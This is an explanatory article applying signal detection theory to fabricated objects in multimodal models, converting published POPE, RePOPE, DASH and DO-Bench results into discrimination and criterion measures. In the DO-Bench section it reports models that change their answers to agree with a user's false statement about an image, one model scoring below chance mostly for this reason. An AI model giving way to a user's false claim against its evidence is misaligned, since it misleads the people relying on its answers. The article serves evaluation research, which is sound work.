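# Signal detection theory applied to false claims and abstention in multimodal models

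## Signal detection theory and how it fits a model's claims

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of decisions based on noisy evidence. An observer, which may be a person, an instrument or a computer program, has to say whether something is present. The evidence from present cases overlaps with the evidence from absent ones, so some mistakes are unavoidable. In the theory, performance depends on how far apart the evidence for present and absent cases lies and, separately, on how much evidence the observer requires before answering "present".

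That separation is useful for a familiar fault of multimodal models, the AI systems that take images, audio or video together with text and answer in text. Such a model sometimes reports a dog in a photograph without one, a siren on a recording of a quiet room, or the contents of a file that nobody attached. Researchers usually call these reports hallucinations. Fabrication is a narrower term for claiming that something is present in the input when it is not. A model can fabricate because its evidence looks much the same with and without the dog, in which case it needs better perception. Or its evidence may separate the two cases quite well, but the model answers "yes" on too little of it. A stricter threshold is then enough, and setting one usually takes far less work than improving perception. Counting fabrications does not show which problem a model has.

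According to *John Swets*, an award profile from the Association for Psychological Science, the psychologist borrowed signal detection theory from the radar experts of the Second World War, who had to pick a few meaningful signals out of random noise. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) traces the underlying idea to Gustav Fechner, who proposed in 1860 that the same weight feels slightly different each time a person lifts it, so errors reflect noise in the nervous system rather than guessing. Wilson Tanner and Swets brought yes/no questions into the framework in 1954, and a 1966 book by David Green and Swets made it a standard tool of psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to sensation.

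Signal detection theory has also been useful in medicine. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, describe a 1949 address to the Radiological Society of North America about different radiologists sometimes classifying the same X-ray differently. They disagreed partly because they had different thresholds for calling an image abnormal. Radiologists were later instructed to read every image leniently first, then reread the positive ones strictly.

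### From an image or a recording to a score

A multimodal model is, roughly, a language model with added components that convert images, audio or video into input it can process. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement for images. A vision encoder converts the image into a series of tokens, each one a list of numbers. A projector then translates those tokens into the format that the language model uses for words, and the question follows as ordinary text tokens. For sound, an audio encoder replaces the vision encoder. *OmniScope* (2026) gives Qwen2.5-Omni as a typical example, with one encoder for video, one for audio, and a projector that feeds both into the same language model. The language model receives all of this as a single sequence and writes its answer one token at a time, computing a probability for every token in its vocabulary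 at each step.

That last step is easy to see with a yes/no question. Just before the first word of the answer, the model assigns one probability to "yes" and another to "no". The answer score is the log-odds, log p(yes) − log p(no). If the model always outputs the more likely of the two words, it says "yes" whenever the score is above zero, so its threshold is zero. Lan and colleagues measured this score on questions about objects that were in the photographs, then again after blacking the objects out. The scores fell, but most stayed above zero, so the model often still answered "yes" despite the lower score.

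Reading the score off a model takes some care because "Yes", "yes" and "yes" with a space in front are different tokens. *CLOSE* (2026), a method for finding invented objects in captions, turns each object that a caption names into the question "Is there a X in this image?" It adds up the probability over the different spellings of the answer and uses the total in deciding whether to reject the mention. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026), an audit of how researchers score a well-known set of yes/no questions about objects, compares a readout of two tokens with one of eight, since the shorter list can leave out forms that the model produces. Where a developer exposes only the text of the answer, researchers cannot get the score and have only counts of "yes" and "no".

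### Four outcomes

Those counts fall into four boxes, depending on what is in the input and what the model answers.

| Outcome | Image: "Is there a bicycle in this photograph?" | Sound: "Does a dog bark in this recording?" |
|---|---|---|
| Hit | There is a bicycle; the model answers yes | A dog barks; the model answers yes |
| Miss (an omission) | There is a bicycle; the model answers no | A dog barks; the model answers no |
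| False alarm (a fabrication) | There is no bicycle; the model answers yes | No dog barks; the model answers yes |
| Correct rejection | There is no bicycle; the model answers no | No dog barks; the model answers no |

The hit rate, H, is the share of present items that the model reports as present. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of absent items that it reports as present. H and F also determine the miss rate, 1 − H, and the rate of correct rejections, 1 − F.

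A test needs items whose correct answer is "yes" and items whose correct answer is "no", because a model that always answers "yes" has a perfect hit rate. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026), a benchmark that includes questions about whether two photographs show the same individual animal, points out that such a model also scores 50% on a balanced test without using the photographs. Testing only one kind of item is an elementary mistake, and Wixted reports that it is still surprisingly common in research on human memory.

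### Two distributions and a threshold

The standard version of the theory, the equal-variance Gaussian model, has three assumptions:

1. Each absent item produces some amount of evidence for "present". Over many items this evidence follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve, which for convenience has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. The evidence from present items follows a curve of the same width, but its mean is higher by an amount d', pronounced "d-prime".
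3. The observer answers "present" whenever the evidence exceeds a fixed threshold, t.

The rest is arithmetic. Write Φ for the function that converts a number of standard deviations into the share of a normal curve lying below that point, and z for its inverse, so that Φ(1) is about 0.84 and z(0.84) is about 1. The false-alarm rate is the part of the absent curve above the threshold, which equals Φ(−t), and therefore z(F) = −t. The hit rate is the part of the present curve above the same threshold, which equals Φ(d' − t), and therefore z(H) = d' − t. Subtract one from the other and the threshold drops out:

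**d' = z(H) − z(F)**

This is discrimination: the distance between the two curves in standard deviations, wherever the threshold happens to be. The threshold needs a number of its own, and the usual choice is its distance from the midpoint between the curves, which lies at d'/2:

**c = t − d'/2 = −(z(H) + z(F))/2**

When the criterion c is 0, the observer favours neither answer. A negative c is a liberal criterion, meaning that the observer answers "present" on little evidence, and a positive c is a conservative one. (Stanislaw and Todorov note that some authors omit the minus sign from the formula, which reverses the meaning.) "Conservative" here means reluctant to say "yes", not prudent. In *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of a multimodal model that assesses damaged buildings, the positive answer is "unsafe", so the conservative setting is the one that lets people stay in damaged buildings.

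On a balanced test such as the animal benchmark, with a neutral threshold, a d' of 0.5 corresponds to 60% correct, 1 to 69%, 2 to 84% and 3 to 93%. A d' of zero is chance. Negative values can come from sampling error or from an observer who has the answers reversed, and such reversals do occur in language models. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six open-weight language models, before and after the training that turns them into assistants, whether German texts came from a human or an AI. The models' answers often ranked the texts in reverse order. A badly placed threshold can't cause this, because moving a threshold doesn't change which items have more evidence behind them.

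The formulas fail when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. Two corrections are common. The log-linear correction adds 0.5 to both the number of hits and the number of false alarms, and 1 to both the number of present items and the number of absent items, before dividing. Its advocates apply it to every data set, even when no rate is extreme. The other correction changes only the extreme rates, replacing 0 with 0.5/n and 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of present items for the hit rate and absent items for the false-alarm rate. Stanislaw and Todorov say this second correction is more common but cite evidence that it may be less satisfactory.

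Neither correction adds information to the data. If a model scores 93 hits out of 100 and no false alarms in 100, the log-linear correction gives a d' of about 4.0. With 930 hits out of 1,000 and no false alarms in 1,000, it gives about 4.8. The observed rates are identical and only the size of the test differs, so a very high d' from a small test deserves little weight.

### Two models with the same accuracy

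Two hypothetical models, A and B, each answer the same 200 questions, 100 about things that are in the image and 100 about things that are not.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 93 | 69 |
| Misses | 7 | 31 |
| False alarms | 31 | 7 |
| Correct rejections | 69 | 93 |
| Correct answers | 162 of 200 (81%) | 162 of 200 (81%) |
| z(H) | 1.476 | 0.496 |
| z(F) | −0.496 | −1.476 |
| d' | 1.97 | 1.97 |
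| c | −0.49 | +0.49 |

Models A and B would tie on a leaderboard but feel quite different to use. Model A reports 31 of every 100 absent objects as present and misses 7 of every 100 present ones, while model B reports 7 and misses 31. They are equally good at telling present objects from absent ones, and differ only in how much evidence each requires before reporting that an object is present.

So model A needs a stricter threshold. Raise it by 0.49 standard deviations, to the midpoint, and the false-alarm rate falls from 0.31 to 0.16 while the hit rate falls from 0.93 to 0.84. Model B needs a looser one: lower its threshold by the same distance, and its hit rate climbs from 0.69 to 0.84 while its false-alarm rate climbs from 0.07 to 0.16. Both models end up in the same place, at 84% correct, which is the most that either can reach on this test. (The midpoint is the best position only if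 the two errors cost the same and present items are as common as absent ones.)

Accuracy rises by a modest three points, but the mix of errors changes a lot for model A. It now fabricates about half as often, but it makes nine more omissions per hundred present items. Its d' is still 1.97, because d' measures the distance between the two distributions, and moving the threshold does not change that distance. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that hits can rise while false alarms fall only if the distributions overlap less. For a multimodal model, that would take something that alters the evidence, such as a better encoder, a sharper image or more training.

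Model C has 69 hits and 31 false alarms. It fabricates exactly as often as model A, but its d' is only 0.99 and its c is zero. If an engineer made both models' thresholds strict enough to bring false alarms down to 7 per hundred, model A would keep 69 of its 93 hits, while model C would keep only 31 of its 69. Model C's evidence separates real objects from imaginary ones poorly, so a stricter threshold rejects real objects almost as readily as imaginary ones. The same distinction between threshold and evidence matters in factories, where quality inspectors tend to find fewer faulty items towards the end of a shift. Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a change in the inspectors' threshold. Remedies aimed at the threshold would fail if the cause were the inspectors' perception.

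A model that simply picks the likelier word can still be biased. If model A's answer scores average −1 for absent items and +3 for present ones, with a standard deviation of 2 in both groups, a threshold at zero produces almost exactly its 93 hits and 31 false alarms. The midpoint between the groups is +1, so zero is half a standard deviation too low. An engineer can correct this by accepting a "yes" only when the score is above 1.

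### The ROC curve

Slide the threshold from one end of the axis to the other, plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at each stop, and the result is a receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. Under the equal-variance model its equation is H = Φ(z(F) + d'), the form that *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) fits to language models' refusals, with unsafe requests as the signal. For a d' of 1.97 the curve runs through these points:

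| False-alarm rate | Hit rate | |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.47 | a very strict threshold |
| 0.07 | 0.69 | model B |
| 0.16 | 0.84 | the midpoint |
| 0.31 | 0.93 | model A |
| 0.50 | 0.98 | a very lenient threshold |

Models A and B are two stops on one curve. Model C sits on a lower one.

The area under the curve, AUROC, sums up discrimination in a single figure: 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It has a concrete meaning. Draw one present item and one absent item at random, and AUROC is the probability that the present one has more evidence behind it. The difference between two independent draws of this kind has mean d' and standard deviation √2, which gives

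**AUROC = Φ(d'/√2)**

The area is 0.92 for models A and B and 0.76 for model C. A researcher who has the recorded answer scores can instead compute the area by trying every possible cut-off, without using the formula or assuming that the scores follow bell curves.

That option matters because the assumption of equal widths is doubtful. A single pair of rates cannot test it, but graded scores can. When z(H) is plotted against z(F) at many cut-offs, the slope of the line equals the spread of the absent curve divided by the spread of the present one, so equal widths give a slope of 1. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, ran this check on three text-only language models answering factual questions, with correct answers as the signal and incorrect ones as the noise, and found slopes below 1 in all 42 conditions, some as low as 0.52. Multimodal models asked about objects may behave differently,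 but there is no obvious reason to expect a slope of exactly 1.

When the two curves have different standard deviations, moving the threshold alone can change d'. Suppose the absent curve has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the present curve has mean 2 and standard deviation 2, for a slope of 0.5. With the threshold at 0.5, the formula gives a d' of 1.25. Raising only the threshold, to 1.5, increases d' to 1.75, but the AUROC is 0.81 in both cases. Someone who had only made the model stricter could therefore report, in good faith, that its discrimination had improved. A small rise in d' that comes with a large change in c is weak evidence of better perception unless the AUROC rises as well.

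Nor does d' belong to a model alone. It belongs to a model together with a set of questions. A refrigerator is a harder absent item in a photograph of a kitchen than in one of a beach, and the usual name for such a plausible absent item is a lure. Suppose lures raise the average evidence for absent items by half a standard deviation. Model A, with its threshold where it was, would go from 31 false alarms per hundred to 50, and its d' would drop from 1.97 to 1.47. (Its measured c would move as well, which is one of several reasons for care in reading that number.)

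### Hallucination as a detection problem

"Sensitivity" means d' in psychology, but in medicine it means a test's hit rate, which rises whenever the threshold falls. Models A and B have identical discrimination, yet their sensitivities in the medical sense are 93% and 69%. Using the terms "hit rate" and "discrimination" instead avoids the confusion.

| Term | Other names for it |
|---|---|
| Hit rate (H) | sensitivity, in medicine; recall or true-positive rate, in machine learning |
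| False-alarm rate (F) | one minus specificity, in medicine; false-positive rate, in machine learning |
| Discrimination (d') | sensitivity or discriminability, in psychology |
| Criterion (c) | response bias, in psychology |

Precision, a separate measure common in machine learning, is the share of "present" answers that are correct. It depends on the base rate, which is how often the thing in question is present.

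Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, explicitly apply the theory to hallucination in AI systems. They propose treating it as a detection problem in which the system must decide whether the evidence justifies an answer, and then either assert one or hold back. A system may then hallucinate because it lacks the relevant knowledge, which they call a sensitivity failure, or because its criterion is too liberal. They add that holding back when the evidence is sufficient should also be measured.

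Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin define the signal slightly differently from the bicycle and barking-dog examples. Their signal is the presence of a supportable answer to a question, so a false alarm is an unsupported assertion and a miss is an unnecessary abstention. In a yes/no test of an image, "no" is itself a claim that can be wrong, and declining to answer is a third response that the two-way scheme leaves out. Their paper is conceptual and reports no measurements of d' or c for any system. It claims that a model may fail in either way, but determining which way real models fail requires hit rates and false-alarm rates from actual tests that include enough items where the target is absent.

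## Fabricated objects: counting false alarms in questions and in descriptions

Researchers have studied objects that models invent when shown photographs more than any other kind of fabrication. They can ask a model yes/no questions about one object at a time, or ask it for a description and check every object it names. Only the yes/no answers give both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, which are needed to calculate d' and c.

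### Polling with yes/no questions

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which became the standard yes/no test. It uses 500 photographs from MSCOCO, a collection whose annotators labelled 80 types of object. For each photograph, POPE has six questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?", three about objects on the photograph's label list and three about objects missing from it. The correct answer is therefore "yes" for 1,500 questions and "no" for the other 1,500.

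POPE has three versions, or splits, which differ in how the absent objects are chosen:

- **Random:** any object that is not in the photograph.
- **Popular:** the objects that are most common in the whole collection but absent from this photograph.
- **Adversarial:** the absent objects that most often appear together with the ones in the photograph.

The popular and adversarial objects are lures. Li and colleagues chose them because, in captions by four models of the time, roughly half of the invented objects in an image came from the ten most common types in the collection.

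Three of the five models in the study answered "yes" to nearly every question. MultiModal-GPT answered "yes" to every question in the popular and adversarial splits, so it scored exactly 50%.

### Recovering both rates from a published table

Papers that use POPE usually print accuracy and the yes-rate, the share of all questions that the model answers with "yes". On a balanced test, accuracy is (H + 1 − F)/2 and the yes-rate is (H + F)/2. Adding the two, or subtracting one from the other, gives

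**H = accuracy + yes-rate − 0.5**

**F = yes-rate − accuracy + 0.5**

The 2023 results look better after this conversion. When the absent objects were chosen at random, the original LLaVA model got 54% of questions right and answered "yes" to 95% of them, for a hit rate of 0.998 and a false-alarm rate of 0.91. Its d' was therefore about 1.5. If its two distributions had equal widths, a neutral threshold would have raised its accuracy to roughly 78%. The estimate is loose because the hit rate rests on three misses in 1,500 questions, but LLaVA clearly had some ability to tell present objects from absent ones despite its low accuracy.

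In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) ran nine open-weight models on a smaller version of POPE, with 200 questions per split. The table below converts their figures for Phi-3.5-Vision and a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B.

| Model and absent objects | Accuracy | Yes-rate | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision, random | 0.870 | 0.390 | 0.76 | 0.02 | 2.76 | +0.67 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision, popular | 0.855 | 0.405 | 0.76 | 0.05 | 2.35 | +0.47 |
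| Phi-3.5-Vision, adversarial | 0.830 | 0.430 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 1.99 | +0.29 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, random | 0.920 | 0.430 | 0.85 | 0.01 | 3.36 | +0.64 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, popular | 0.885 | 0.465 | 0.85 | 0.08 | 2.44 | +0.18 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, adversarial | 0.850 | 0.500 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 2.07 | 0.00 |

For Phi-3.5-Vision with random objects, for instance, z(0.76) is 0.71 and z(0.02) is −2.05. Their difference is 2.76, and minus half their sum is 0.67.

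The three splits use the same "yes" questions and differ only in their absent objects, so the hit rate is the same in all three. Stronger lures move the absent distribution closer to the present one, which lowers d' by 0.77 for Phi-3.5-Vision and by 1.29 for Qwen3-VL-8B.

The criterion c also falls, from a cautious value with random objects to a neutral one with adversarial objects. Qwen3-VL-8B's answers to the "yes" questions did not change, so the lower c does not show that the model relaxed its standard. The criterion is measured from the midpoint between the two distributions, and when the absent distribution moves up, the midpoint moves up by half as much. With H fixed, any change in d' therefore changes c by half as much in the same direction. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) had the same problem with text models that had to tell word pairs they had generated from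 pairs they had received. Every model had a perfect hit rate, so d' and c both depended on false alarms alone, and neither could separate discrimination from bias.

Each split has only 100 absent objects, so the rise from 2 false alarms to 10 does not give a very precise estimate of the drop in Phi-3.5-Vision's d'. The standard error of that drop is about 0.34 if the two sets of absent objects are treated as independent samples. A larger run gives almost the same result, though. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* includes counts from the full splits of 3,000 questions, with 43 false alarms for random objects, 112 for popular and 182 for adversarial. From random to adversarial, d' falls from 2.72 to 1.95 and c from 0.54 to 0.19, while hits fall slightly, from 1,191 to 1,174.

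Comparing c across models is safer when every model answers the same questions, because the lures are then the same for all. These are five of the nine models on the adversarial split:

| Model | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.74 | 0.02 | 2.70 | +0.71 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 0.76 | 0.10 | 1.99 | +0.29 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 0.93 | 0.32 | 1.94 | −0.50 |
| Molmo2-4B | 0.95 | 0.40 | 1.90 | −0.70 |
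| Pixtral-12B | 0.92 | 0.47 | 1.48 | −0.66 |

Even on this one simple test, different models fabricate for different reasons. Molmo2-4B fabricates four times as often as Phi-3.5-Vision, but their d' values are nearly equal, so the difference is almost entirely in their thresholds. Pixtral-12B has a threshold similar to Molmo2-4B's and worse discrimination. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has the strictest threshold of the five and is the best at telling present objects from absent ones, although some of its lead in d' could be an artefact, because a strict threshold inflates d' if the present distribution is wider than the absent one.

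### Wrong labels and crowded leaderboards

Hong and Quan also found that POPE scores were approaching a ceiling. Seven of their nine models scored above 85%, and the top six were less than three points apart on F1, a measure that combines precision with the hit rate. Incorrect labels account for part of this apparent ceiling.

For *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025), two people relabelled all 500 photographs in POPE. Of the questions that POPE marks "yes", 9.3% had the wrong answer and another 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of those marked "no". The original annotators had labelled a scooter as a motorcycle and parsley as broccoli, and had missed people standing behind glass. POPE therefore counts a miss when a model correctly says that the photograph of parsley contains no broccoli.

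This noise affects the hit rate most, and so it distorts both d' and c. Neuhaus and Hein published full counts for 17 models before and after the corrections, which makes the damage easy to calculate. Here are two of the models on the adversarial split:

| Model and labels | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B, original | 0.935 | 0.241 | 2.22 | −0.40 |
| InternVL2.5-26B, corrected | 0.989 | 0.212 | 3.09 | −0.75 |
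| Ovis2-8B, original | 0.860 | 0.088 | 2.43 | +0.14 |
| Ovis2-8B, corrected | 0.942 | 0.076 | 3.00 | −0.07 |

With the original labels, Ovis2-8B seems slightly better at discrimination than InternVL2.5-26B, and slightly conservative. With the corrected labels, the two models discriminate about equally well, and both lean towards "yes", InternVL2.5-26B much more strongly. However, Ovis2-8B ranks third on corrected F1 and InternVL2.5-26B thirteenth, a gap that mostly reflects the difference between their thresholds.

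Corrected labels have a similar effect on measures based on scores. *SpecLook* (2026) is a method that lets a model answer after one look at an image when a second seems unnecessary. By POPE's labels, 234 of those quick answers were wrong. Under the corrected labels, 137 of the 234 were right, 41 were removed as ambiguous, and 56 were still wrong. With one of the two models tested, the corrected labels raised the AUROC of the method's reliability score, which should rank right answers above wrong ones, from 0.805 to 0.896.

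The random split produces so few false alarms that label errors greatly distort the count. Correcting the labels almost doubled it for most of the 17 models. A false-alarm rate of 1% or 2% on random objects is therefore weak evidence about a current model.

### Searching for images that trigger a false "yes"

POPE's lures come from a list of 80 object types and a set of 500 photographs. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, went looking for lures among the billions of images in ReLAION-5B, a collection gathered from the web. Their search runs automatically, in four steps:

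1. For an object such as a dam, a language model writes 50 descriptions of scenes that might make a model report a dam where there is none.
2. These descriptions either serve directly as search queries or provide the starting point for an image generator. In the second case, the program adjusts the generated image until the multimodal model says "yes" to the dam while a separate object detector finds no dam in it.
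3. Each query retrieves 20 real images. The program keeps those for which the model says "yes" and the detector, set to flag even a faint possibility of the object, says "no".
4. For each image kept, the program retrieves 50 similar ones and checks whether the same mistake recurs. It then groups the successful images into clusters.

Across 380 objects and three models, the search found more than 19,000 clusters containing about 950,000 images. Some of the errors have an obvious explanation, such as a model reporting a fireboat in pictures of water cannons. Others are strange. PaliGemma, a small model from Google, reported a leopard in pictures of beads, and a version of LLaVA-NeXT reported a dam in pictures of cartoon frogs. Lures based on which objects commonly appear together would probably have missed these stranger errors.

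An automatic search can make errors if the detector overlooks a real object. In a hand check of ten images for each object, 5.2% of the images contained the object and 7.8% were ambiguous. Both rates were much higher on POPE, where Augustin and colleagues checked 137 of PaliGemma's supposed false alarms and found that 25.5% of the images contained the object and 22.6% were ambiguous.

The researchers also measured hit rates on ordinary photographs, which helps to separate the two causes of fabrication. Three versions of LLaVA-NeXT share a vision encoder and a training procedure but use different language models. On images that the generator-based search had found for PaliGemma, the version built on Vicuna answered "yes" to 43% and the version built on Llama to 22%. Their hit rates were 87% for Vicuna and 81% for Llama. That gives a d' of 1.30 and a c of about −0.5 for Vicuna, against 1.65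 and −0.05 for Llama. Changing the language model therefore altered both the threshold and the discrimination.

To build a shared test, DASH-B, the team selected images that triggered a false "yes" in two further models, had people verify them, and added images that do contain the objects. The test covers 70 objects and about 2,600 images. About half the images contain the object in question, so the hit rate can again be calculated from the published figures.

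| Model | F on POPE | F on DASH-B | H on DASH-B | d' on DASH-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-3B | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.97 | 1.64 |
| Ovis2-8B | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 1.92 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.07 (valid replies only) | 0.23 | 0.96 | 2.47 |

PaliGemma2-3B is one of the most conservative models on POPE, with a c of about +0.3 under the corrected labels, but its c on DASH-B is −1.05. The images changed between the two tests while the model's threshold stayed the same, and a threshold that is strict for ordinary photographs is far too low for the images in DASH-B.

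The researchers chose the images without the object because they cause fabrications, so these false-alarm rates do not estimate how often people will meet fabrications in everyday use. All four models are also well behind current ones. DASH does show that a model with a false-alarm rate of 3% on familiar photographs can still be wrong more than half the time on large groups of real images.

### Varying the evidence and the expectation separately

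A lure changes what the model sees and what it might expect at the same time. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DO-Bench*, tried to vary these two things independently. They generated 124 scenes, each with an out-of-place object that is present and a typical object that an image editor has erased. Every scene provides ten questions, for 1,240 in total:

- Four ask about the present object in the full scene. One is neutral, and in the other three the user first says "I suspect", "I believe" or "I am certain" that the object is not there.
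- Four ask about the erased object in the same way, with the user's statement again contradicting the picture.
- Two ask the neutral question about the present object again, once with the image cropped to the object and its neighbours and once with it cropped to the object alone.

PerceptionAbility, a score computed from the cropped views, is 100 minus the average percentage of misses. A second score, PriorRobust, summarises how well the model resists the user's false statements. The best possible result on both is 100.

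| Model | PerceptionAbility | PriorRobust |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B | 89.1 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.5 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 81.1 | 61.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.5 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.7 | 81.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.7 | 91.5 |

The first score covers only objects that are present, so in signal detection terms it is a hit rate, and a model could reach 100 by always saying "yes". This is probably why InstructBLIP, a 2023 model with the lowest accuracy in the study (29%), beats GPT-5.2 on it. Measuring discrimination would also require crops of places where the object is missing.

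On the second score, a change in threshold can look exactly like a loss of discrimination. Suppose a user's statement changes only the threshold, so that "I am certain there is none" makes the model stricter and a claim that the object is there makes it more lenient. DO-Bench uses the first statement when the object is present and the second when it is absent, so the model's hits will fall and its false alarms will rise even though its discrimination hasn't changed.

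The effect is large enough to turn d' negative. DO-Bench has six present questions for every four absent ones, so the yes-rate equals 0.6H + 0.4F. LLaVA-v1.5-7B had a hit rate of 0.375 and a yes-rate of 0.473, which puts its false-alarm rate at 0.62 and its d' at −0.62. Its d' was negative mostly because it agreed with the user. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the same calculation gives a hit rate of 0.44 and a false-alarm rate of 0.02, so it missed more than half of the present objects but hardly ever accepted an absent one. The accuracies, hit rates and yes-rates printed for the three closed models are inconsistent with one another under this design, so they cannot be converted. To isolate the threshold, an experimenter would have to pair each statement with both the present and the absent object.

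DO-Bench offers suggestive evidence that the two influences are separable. For four sizes of InternVL2.5, Wang and colleagues combined every version of the user's statement with every view of the present object. Misses fell as the crop became tighter and rose as the user sounded more certain. For most sizes the curves were roughly parallel, as one would expect if cropping strengthened the evidence while the statement moved the threshold. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the comparisons again include only present objects. The general trends also appeared in a small set based on 50 real photographs, so they are less likely to result from the use of artificial images.

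### Counting inventions in a free description

People usually ask a model to describe a picture rather than question it about one object after another, so the model's captions determine which objects are mentioned. Li and colleagues tested two models and found that their captions agreed fairly well with their answers to questions about objects. InstructBLIP answered "no" for 1,303 objects, none of which appeared in its captions, and MiniGPT-4 answered "no" for 1,445, of which five appeared. InstructBLIP answered "yes" for all 664 objects that it mentioned in captions, and MiniGPT-4 did so for 961 of 1,034. A model apparently needs at least as much evidence to mention an object in a caption as to answer "yes" when asked about it.

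The usual measure of invention in descriptions is CHAIR, which Anna Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018. A program extracts the objects named in each caption and compares them with the image's labels. It then calculates two figures:

**CHAIR_I = invented objects / all objects mentioned**

**CHAIR_S = captions with at least one invented object / all captions**

Neither CHAIR_I nor CHAIR_S is a false-alarm rate. CHAIR_I divides by the number of objects the model mentioned, so it corresponds to one minus precision. A false-alarm rate would divide by the number of absent objects the model could have mentioned. CHAIR_S rises with the number of objects per caption, even if each mention is equally reliable.

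Both figures favor descriptions that say little. A model that writes "A dog." for every picture of a dog gets a perfect score. *Attention-space Contrastive Guidance for Efficient Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (2026) therefore recommends reporting F1 alongside CHAIR, to distinguish models that fabricate less from those that merely describe less. Another option is to report object coverage, the share of the objects in an image that the description mentions. Coverage is the description's hit rate, and one minus coverage is its omission rate, though leaving out an unimportant object may not count as a miss.

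### Why d' is undefined for a description

Calculating d' requires a false-alarm rate (F) as well as a hit rate. F requires a count of absent items, but a description has no definite number of them. When a model describes a kitchen, every absent object it leaves out is a correct rejection, including a giraffe, a submarine, a second refrigerator and an endless list of other things.

For a description, the false-alarm rate F depends on how many absent objects we choose to count, and so does d'. Suppose a kitchen contains five objects and a description names four of them plus three that are not there. If the list of possible objects is the 80 types in MSCOCO, then 75 are absent, F is 0.04 and d' is 2.6. If the list is 10,000 nouns, the same description has an F of 0.0003 and a d' of 4.3.

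A fixed list of objects makes the calculation possible, as long as everyone uses the same one. *Test-Time Hallucination Control in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses OPOPE alongside CHAIR. OPOPE samples present and absent objects, with the same random, popular and adversarial versions as POPE, and checks which of them appear in the caption, so correct rejections can be counted. But it misses invented objects that are not in the sample, and leaving an object out of a caption is weaker than answering "no", because a caption that doesn't mention a toaster doesn't deny that there is one.

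Free-response ROC analysis, a method from radiology, does not require a count of correct rejections. A radiologist looking for tumours on a scan marks every suspicious spot and gives each mark a confidence rating, but there is no natural count of the spots rightly left alone. The vertical axis still shows the hit rate, which is the share of real tumours marked, but the horizontal axis shows the average number of false marks per image instead of the false-alarm rate. The analyst traces the curve by counting only the most confident marks first and then adding less confident ones, so it runs upwards and to the right.

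The number of false marks has no upper limit, so the area under the whole curve cannot be interpreted like an AUROC. Analysts can instead compare hit rates at an agreed number of false marks, such as one per image. The same plot works for descriptions, with object coverage on one axis and invented objects per description on the other. A model has a better curve if it finds more real objects for the same number of invented ones, while just saying more only moves it along the same curve.

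### Description length as a threshold

Small changes in a prompt can move a model a long way along that curve. Li and colleagues gave five models two nearly synonymous instructions, "Generate a short caption of the image" and "Provide a brief description of the given image".

| Model | Average length | CHAIR_I (%) | CHAIR_S (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 35.8 → 98.5 | 14.8 → 30.2 | 25.4 → 76.8 |
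| LLaVA | 64.3 → 90.7 | 10.5 → 18.8 | 32.7 → 62.7 |
| MultiModal-GPT | 11.6 → 45.7 | 11.1 → 18.2 | 15.0 → 36.2 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 24.7 → 116.2 | 6.7 → 9.2 | 9.5 → 31.5 |
| InstructBLIP | 8.5 → 7.5 | 2.6 → 2.5 | 3.7 → 3.4 |

Four of the models wrote much longer captions after the second instruction, and those captions contained many more fabricated objects. InstructBLIP's captions stayed at about eight words, and its scores barely changed. Its good result in this comparison may be due as much to short captions as to accuracy.

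These figures don't count the additional real objects that longer descriptions mention. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, by Zheng, Qian and colleagues, also reports coverage, for a later version of LLaVA with and without several changes to how it picks its words. With ordinary decoding, the model's descriptions averaged 100.8 in length. For every 100 objects in the images, they included about 80 and added about 29 that were not there (calculated from the reported precision and coverage). With CODE, a form of contrastive decoding, the average length fell to 88.3, and the counts fell to about 77 real objects and 25 fabricated ones.

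The longer descriptions thus contained both more real objects and more invented ones. About a quarter of the objects they named were invented, but inventions made up more than half of the increase over the shorter descriptions. Lowering the threshold for naming an object would produce this pattern, because each reduction adds objects with weaker evidence than those already named. The comparison is imperfect because CODE changes more than the length of the descriptions.

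Newer models show the same tradeoff. On AMBER, a benchmark with more detailed labels, Qwen2-VL covered 71.8% of the objects, and 50.3% of its descriptions contained an invented object. With ICD, another contrastive method, coverage rose to 74.9%, which would look like an improvement on its own, but the share of descriptions with an invented object also rose to 74.9%.

Models can also differ in how well they discriminate between real and absent objects. On AMBER, LLaVA-1.5 covered only 50.2% of the objects and invented objects in 47.9% of its descriptions. Qwen2-VL found far more real objects while fabricating at a similar rate, which is hard to explain by a looser threshold and suggests better discrimination.

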